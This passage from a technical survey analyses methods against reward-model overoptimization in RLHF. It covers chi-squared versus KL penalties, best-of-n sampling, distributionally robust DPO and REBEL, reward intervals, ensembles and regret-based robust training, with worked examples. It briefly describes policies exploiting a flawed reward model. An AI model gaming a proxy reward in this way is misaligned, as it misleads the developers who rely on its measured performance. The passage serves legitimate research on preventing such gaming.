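With these measures, tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse if n is too large. Their remedy is to use the n samples to approximate a quantilizer with a cap of M. Its regret is at most a constant times

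M × (ranking error) + (the part of π* above the cap) + 1/n

The middle term is E_ref[max(L − M, 0)], where L is now the density ratio of π* to the reference policy. Because M and n are separate, more samples don't increase the bound. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can be worse than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best λ. The chi-squared method's weights depend on the sizes of the scores, but in their setting only the order of the scores is reliable.

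Whether this counts against chi-squared depends on which failures developers want to prevent. The ranking error in the four-response example is 0.0148. If response 4 were catastrophic instead of worthless, it would rise to 0.0198, however bad the catastrophe, while the MSE would grow with the square of the harm. A small ranking error therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Win rates suit chat and creative writing, where one answer is somewhat better than another. For rare disasters, the MSE is more relevant, if someone can estimate it.

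### Where the match is weaker

The theorem for χPO assumes that one of the candidate policies is the best one under the true reward and the mixed penalty, which amounts to assuming that the true reward lies in the model class. The remaining error then comes from limited data and shrinks as n grows. More data doesn't remove systematic bias in the labels, however. Suppose annotators overrate confident wrong answers by 1, and these make up 4% of the reference policy's responses. The MSE is then at least 0.04 with any amount of data, and a policy that gives only such answers has an average error of 1.

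The transfer bound still holds for biased errors, since its proof doesn't depend on the source of Δ. But the MSE is hard to measure in this case, because new labels from the same annotators would agree with the reward model and make the error look close to zero. A developer who set λ from that estimate would choose far too weak a penalty. Chi-squared still measures how much a known error can grow, but it can't detect the error that these labels miss.

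Even without bias, the best λ depends on a good policy's coverage coefficient C, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose λ from data. If developers set λ proportional to 1/√n without using C, the guarantee scales with C instead of √C, so it is ten times weaker when C is 100. Moderate mistakes matter less, since a λ ten times too large or too small only triples the regret bound above.

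Squared error also counts an underestimate the same as an overestimate, although only overestimates make a policy look better than it is. For the transfer bound alone, one could use the average square of the overestimates. For regret, underestimates matter too, because they can hide a good policy, as in the example with 100 groups. A developer who mainly wants to avoid ending up below the reference policy can therefore justify a weaker chi-squared penalty than one who wants to compete with the best covered policy.

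Coverage of one good policy is no longer enough when preferences don't come from any reward function, for example when people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A good policy must do well against every other policy, including those the data cover poorly. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the density ratio of a best policy never exceeds 2, yet every algorithm has a gap of at least ⅛ in one of them, however much data it has. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) studies choosing among n samples in this setting, and proves upper and lower bounds that both grow like the error in the preference model times a coverage coefficient.

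### Faster rates for KL

Several recent theorems are much more favorable to KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL-penalized policy can reach regret ε with about 1/ε samples, instead of the 1/ε² for χPO. The data need to cover only one policy, the best one under the penalty. The algorithm first lowers each estimated reward, by more where data are scarce. With high probability this leaves no overestimates, so the lowered estimates provide the protection that the KL penalty lacks.

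But their regret includes the penalty, so a policy has zero regret if it matches the one that the true reward would produce with the same λ, even if it hardly improves on the reference.

For chi-squared, a short calculation shows why this measure gives faster rates. If no density ratio reaches zero, the fitted policy has L = 1 + (r − m)/λ, as before, and the policy for the true reward has the same form. The penalized objective is quadratic in L, so the regret is λ/2 times the average squared difference between the two ratios, which equals

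Var_ref(Δ)/(2λ)

This bound depends on the squared error, so it shrinks like 1/n, and it doesn't involve coverage. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for every divergence whose f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number. For KL, the curvature of f is 1/t, which approaches zero as the density ratio grows. The regret then depends on the error under policies that favor high-reward responses, and coverage matters again. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations and on a data set of handwritten digits, where the effect of coverage under KL faded as the data grew.

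Doing well on the true reward requires λ to shrink as the sample size n grows. The penalty on π* and the term Var_ref(Δ)/(2λ) then balance at about 1/√n, so the faster rate no longer holds.

A KL penalty can even work without the pessimistic margin. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a policy that uses the current reward estimate without adjustment. When it keeps collecting feedback on its own responses, its total regret over T rounds, again counting the penalty, grows only like log T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL policy's density ratios lie between exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ), so it never entirely stops sampling any response. The regret bound also contains a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 but 22,000 at λ = 0.1. KL therefore looks good when the penalty is strong, or when new labels can correct the reward model on the responses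 that the policy now favors, while the case for chi-squared applies to fixed data.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, by Wu and colleagues, extends the log T result to other divergences. The constant in its bound depends on how much a small change in reward shifts the density ratio. Under KL, a small change shifts every ratio by the same percentage, apart from normalization. Under the mixed penalty f(t) = t log t + (t − 1)², the percentage is smaller by a factor of 1 + 2t, or 21 for a response that is 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. In the paper's simulations with 10 actions, the mixed penalty had smaller gaps than KL, but each gap was measured against that penalty's own best policy, so the results don't show which policy earned more reward. The theorem doesn't cover pure chi-squared because the best policy under that penalty can give a response zero probability.

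Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets an even faster rate by judging the fitted reward only on whether it ranks the best response first. If the true reward lies in the model class, and the best response leads by a fixed margin under every reward function in that class, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The margin is a strong assumption for language, where a good answer has many paraphrases and near-ties are common.

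The exponential rate can also be slow in practice. If the reference probability of each rare action in the four-action example is fixed at one in a million, the margin is ½, as Kang's theorem requires. The chance of seeing neither rare action falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, but it is still 37% after 250,000 comparisons.

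## Worst cases over prompts, preference data and plausible rewards

Developers can also choose an ambiguity set directly, based on what they think might be wrong, and train against its worst case. Some sets contain distributions of prompts or preference data, and others contain reward functions.

### Shifting the training data

A model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) give the example of annotators who prefer to comfort a stressed worker, while later users want practical advice. Their adversary may change the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels within a ball around the training data. They train the policy to minimize the highest average DPO loss in that ball. They call the method KLDPO when the ball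 uses KL divergence and WDPO when it uses Wasserstein distance.

KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ plays the same role as λ in a KL penalty. WDPO needs a different algorithm because a Wasserstein adversary alters the examples rather than reweighting them. For a small radius, these changes raise the average loss by about the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the example, so WDPO adds that amount to the ordinary loss. Text is discrete, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to a numerical representation, such as token embeddings.

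Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, apply similar adversaries to REBEL, a method that fits the policy by regression. For two responses to a prompt, REBEL adjusts the policy until the change in their log probability ratio matches the difference in their rewards, and its loss is the squared mismatch. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the worst-case average loss is the minimum over η of

η + √((1 + ρ) × average of max(loss − η, 0)²)

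The algorithm finds η by sorting the losses and running a binary search, then weights each example in proportion to max(loss − η, 0). The paper mistakenly prints 2ρ in place of 1 + ρ. For any ρ below ½, the expression with 2ρ falls without limit as η falls.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation in both stages of RLHF. The adversary reweights the comparisons in each batch during reward-model training and the prompts during policy training. In the second stage, the policy still generates the responses and the reward model's scores stay fixed.

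The table shows the weights that three of these adversaries would give to a batch of four comparisons.

| Loss | Ordinary weight | KL, τ = 1 | χ² ball, ρ = 0.5 | Total variation ball, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 16% | 23% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 25% | 65% | 54% | 45% |

### Results under changed preferences

In a controlled test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation toward anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and lost much of its reward as the mixture changed, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly steady. Sahu and Wells repeated this test and found their chi-squared method the most stable.

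Xu and colleagues also ran general benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 versus 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 versus 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). The DPO baseline in mathematics looks weak, since the 1-billion-parameter model scored up to 0.08 after DPO, so some of the gain may come from avoiding damage that DPO did to the larger model. The reweighting was also extreme. By the published formula, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight at τ = 0.01 and about 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005, a setting they also tried.

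Sahu and Wells trained on one set of prompts and tested on human preference pairs from another set. They counted a win when training had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With a 1-billion-parameter model, DPO won on 72.1% of pairs, REBEL on 73.8% and the chi-squared version of REBEL on 77.3%, with margins of error between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The KL version won on 76.4%, so the choice of divergence mattered less than having an adversary. This measure uses existing responses, so it doesn't test whether the policy's own responses exploit the reward model.

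Mandal and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Radius | Average | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

At a radius of 0.2, the rise in the average is within the margin of error. The gain in reasoning is about twice its standard error, but the loss on hard chat questions is more than three times its standard error. At a radius of 1, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst comparison in each batch, and accuracy falls below chance.

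Their robust DPO did better, raising accuracy on one unfamiliar data set from 61.1% to 64.4%. But accuracy on the training distribution also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at the largest radius. Protection against a shift should normally lower accuracy when there is no shift, so the reweighting may have helped training for some other reason.

### Why the reward model's mistakes remain

Suppose a policy has learned to exploit the reward model on half of all prompts, where its responses have a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. On the other half, both rewards are 2. The average proxy reward is 6 and the average true reward is 1. An adversary that can move 0.2 of the probability between prompts moves it to the unexploited half, where the proxy reward is lower. This reduces the average proxy reward to 4.4, which is more than four times the true average. Training against this adversary also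 gives less weight to the exploited prompts, because the policy appears to do best on them.

Reweighting preference data has a similar limit. The DPO loss depends only on pairs in the data set, so a bad response that the policy has come to favor adds nothing to the loss if it is missing from the data. KL and chi-squared adversaries can't add the missing response. A Wasserstein adversary can alter examples, but a small radius keeps the altered examples close to the originals. REBEL uses the reward model's scores as regression targets, so a perfect fit reproduces their errors.

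These methods can help indirectly if the responses that the reward model overrates are rare but present in the data, because the adversary gives more weight to poorly fitted comparisons. However, it also gives more weight to wrong labels. Suppose a model assigns the better response a reward 2 higher in every pair, and 5% of the labels are wrong. The mislabelled pairs then have a loss 2 higher than the others, so KLDPO with τ = 1 gives them 28% of the weight.

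Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work. Sahu and Wells, however, describe distribution shift as "also known as overoptimization" and cite the results on χPO as support for their method. Both methods use the chi-squared divergence, but they offer different protection. χPO penalizes the policy's divergence from the reference policy, whereas Sahu and Wells's ball limits changes to the data.

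### Intervals and ensembles of rewards

An ambiguity set protects directly against reward errors only if it contains other reward functions. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put an interval around each estimated reward. If the true reward of a response lies within κ of its estimate, the worst case for every policy is the estimate minus κ. With a KL penalty, one can then get the best policy without retraining, by multiplying the ordinary policy's probabilities by exp(−κ/λ) and rescaling them to sum to 1.

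The intervals must differ between responses to have any effect, since subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the policy. In the four-response example with a KL penalty and λ = 1, setting κ to 10 for response 4 and 0 for the others raises the true reward from 0.02 to 1.33.

Ahmed and colleagues calculate κ from the number of comparisons linking each response to the others. With only two responses, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves κ. The formula requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the responses. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone will compare, so some kind of generalization from similar responses would have to replace these counts.

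In a small grid world with few comparisons for some actions and extra randomness at test time, the method earned 0.609 on average, against 0.570 for DPO, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. The language-model test is much less informative. It used a score based on the margin between the two responses in a pair instead of the intervals, and preference accuracy stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval that included chance.

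Another approach represents each response's reward as a distribution, for example the scores from an ensemble of reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lets a KL adversary reweight this distribution and uses the worst case as the response's reward. A very large penalty weight λ gives the ensemble's mean, and a very small λ gives its minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus variance/(2λ). Developers had already used all three rules without knowing which assumptions they implied.

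If eight of ten reward models score a response 10 and two score it 0, the mean is 8. The adversary lowers this to 5.9 at λ = 5 and to 1.6 at λ = 1. If all ten mistakenly score the response 10, the worst case is 10 at any λ. Reward models trained on the same data often share mistakes. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress calibration, meaning that the spread of scores should match the size of the actual errors. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

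### Regret in place of value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimizing the worst loss of value is often too pessimistic. They prefer to minimize the worst regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function.

Their set is a Wasserstein ball around the proxy reward. Because the proxy is a single reward function, the set reduces to every reward function whose differences from the proxy, added up over all responses to a prompt, total at most ρ. For a policy π, the worst cases are

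- worst value: E_π[r] − ρ × (the largest probability π gives any response)
- worst regret: ρ + (the largest value of r − ρπ over responses) − E_π[r]

An adversary that minimizes value cuts the reward of the policy's most likely response, but an adversary that maximizes regret can instead raise the reward of one response that the policy gives too rarely.

Suppose a prompt has two responses with proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and ρ = 2.

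| Probability of the first response | Proxy reward | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximizing the worst value gives an even split, which doesn't use the proxy's ranking. Minimizing the worst regret gives the first response 75% of the time. If ρ is below 1, both rules always give the first response. Once ρ exceeds 1, the value rule switches immediately to an even split, while the regret rule approaches one gradually as ρ grows.

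Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's. The most harmful reward errors break this condition. In the four-response example, the error on response 4 is 10, so ρ = 10 is just large enough to include the true reward. The regret rule then gives response 4 with probability 0.9 and response 3 with probability 0.1, for a true reward of 0.2. The value rule has several equally good solutions, such as an even split between responses 3 and 4, all with a true reward of 1.0.

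The regret rule does badly here because it also guards against response 4 being better than its score. If response 4's true reward were 20, the even split would give up 9. Guarding against underestimates is reasonable when choosing between plausible good options, but overoptimization comes from overestimates. Neither rule uses the reference policy, so both allow the same error on a response with a reference probability of 1% as on one with 50%. Much of the pessimism attributed to worst-case value comes from this choice of the set of plausible rewards, and intervals based on data would not force an even split between well-tested responses.

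The regret method still did best in their experiments. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one. The peak gain in the larger model's score was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a standard training algorithm) and 0.79 for the value method. But a simpler version of the regret method, which gave its whole bonus to one sampled response, gained only 1.17. The best version spread the bonus over several responses and increased the radius as the policy moved away from its starting point.

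The probability of any complete response is tiny, so the algorithm rescales probabilities to sum to 1 within each sampled group. The experiment therefore compares practical approximations of the two rules, so it is weaker evidence about the exact formulas. Reporting the peak also assumes that developers know when to stop.

### Choosing the radius

Each set requires different information:

| Ambiguity set | What its radius limits | What a developer needs to know |
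|---|---|---|
| KL, chi-squared or total variation ball over data | How much the mix of users, prompts or labels changes | Likely shares of each group after deployment |
| Wasserstein ball over data | How far examples move | Which prompts and responses count as similar |
| Interval for each reward | The error on each response | Comparison counts and the range of true rewards |
| Ensemble with a KL adversary | How much the scores shift toward the lowest ones | Whether disagreement tracks actual error |
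| Wasserstein ball around the proxy reward | The total error on each prompt | Trusted scores for some responses, and how errors grow during training |

The interval method also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Its guaranteed intervals grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, as does the regret bound for χPO.

For the last set in the table, Wang and colleagues start from the average disagreement between the proxy and a stronger reward model on a small sample. During training, they add to this a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The Donsker–Varadhan bound motivates this adjustment. Because the bound's other term depends on the unknown error, developers have to tune the multiple on held-out prompts using the stronger model's scores.

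For balls over data, Sahu and Wells describe a trade-off between coverage (the ball contains the distribution that generated the data) and how fast the parameter error shrinks. With n examples, a KL or chi-squared radius must shrink no faster than about 1/n to maintain coverage. Their proof that the error shrinks like 1/√n, as in ordinary training, needs a radius of about 1/n². For a radius of about 1/n, they prove only a rate of n^(−1/4), and they suspect that no method can do better while maintaining coverage.

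In a simulated population of 15 groups, radii proportional to 1/n kept the intended coverage, but the error fell more slowly, at close to n^(−1/4). Radii proportional to 1/n² restored the faster rate, but the ball usually did not contain the true distribution.

For chi-squared, though, the slow rate is probably not permanent. The adversary adds at most √(ρ × variance of the loss) to the average loss. Moving the parameters a distance d from their best values raises the average loss by roughly a multiple of d², but lowers the standard deviation by at most a multiple of d. The robust solution therefore lies within a distance proportional to √ρ of the ordinary one. If ρ is proportional to 1/n, that distance shrinks like 1/√n, which agrees with Duchi and Namkoong's result on the bias of robust estimates. Sahu and Wells prove their lower bound for a broader class of objectives, and the slow decline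 in their simulation may reflect their sample sizes.

Coverage in this sense also gives no guarantee about future users. With 16,000 examples and 15 groups, the radius for 90% coverage is about 0.0013. If a group that makes up 5% of the training data grows to 20% of users, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.47, roughly 360 times that radius. More data from the old population would shrink the radius without changing the divergence.
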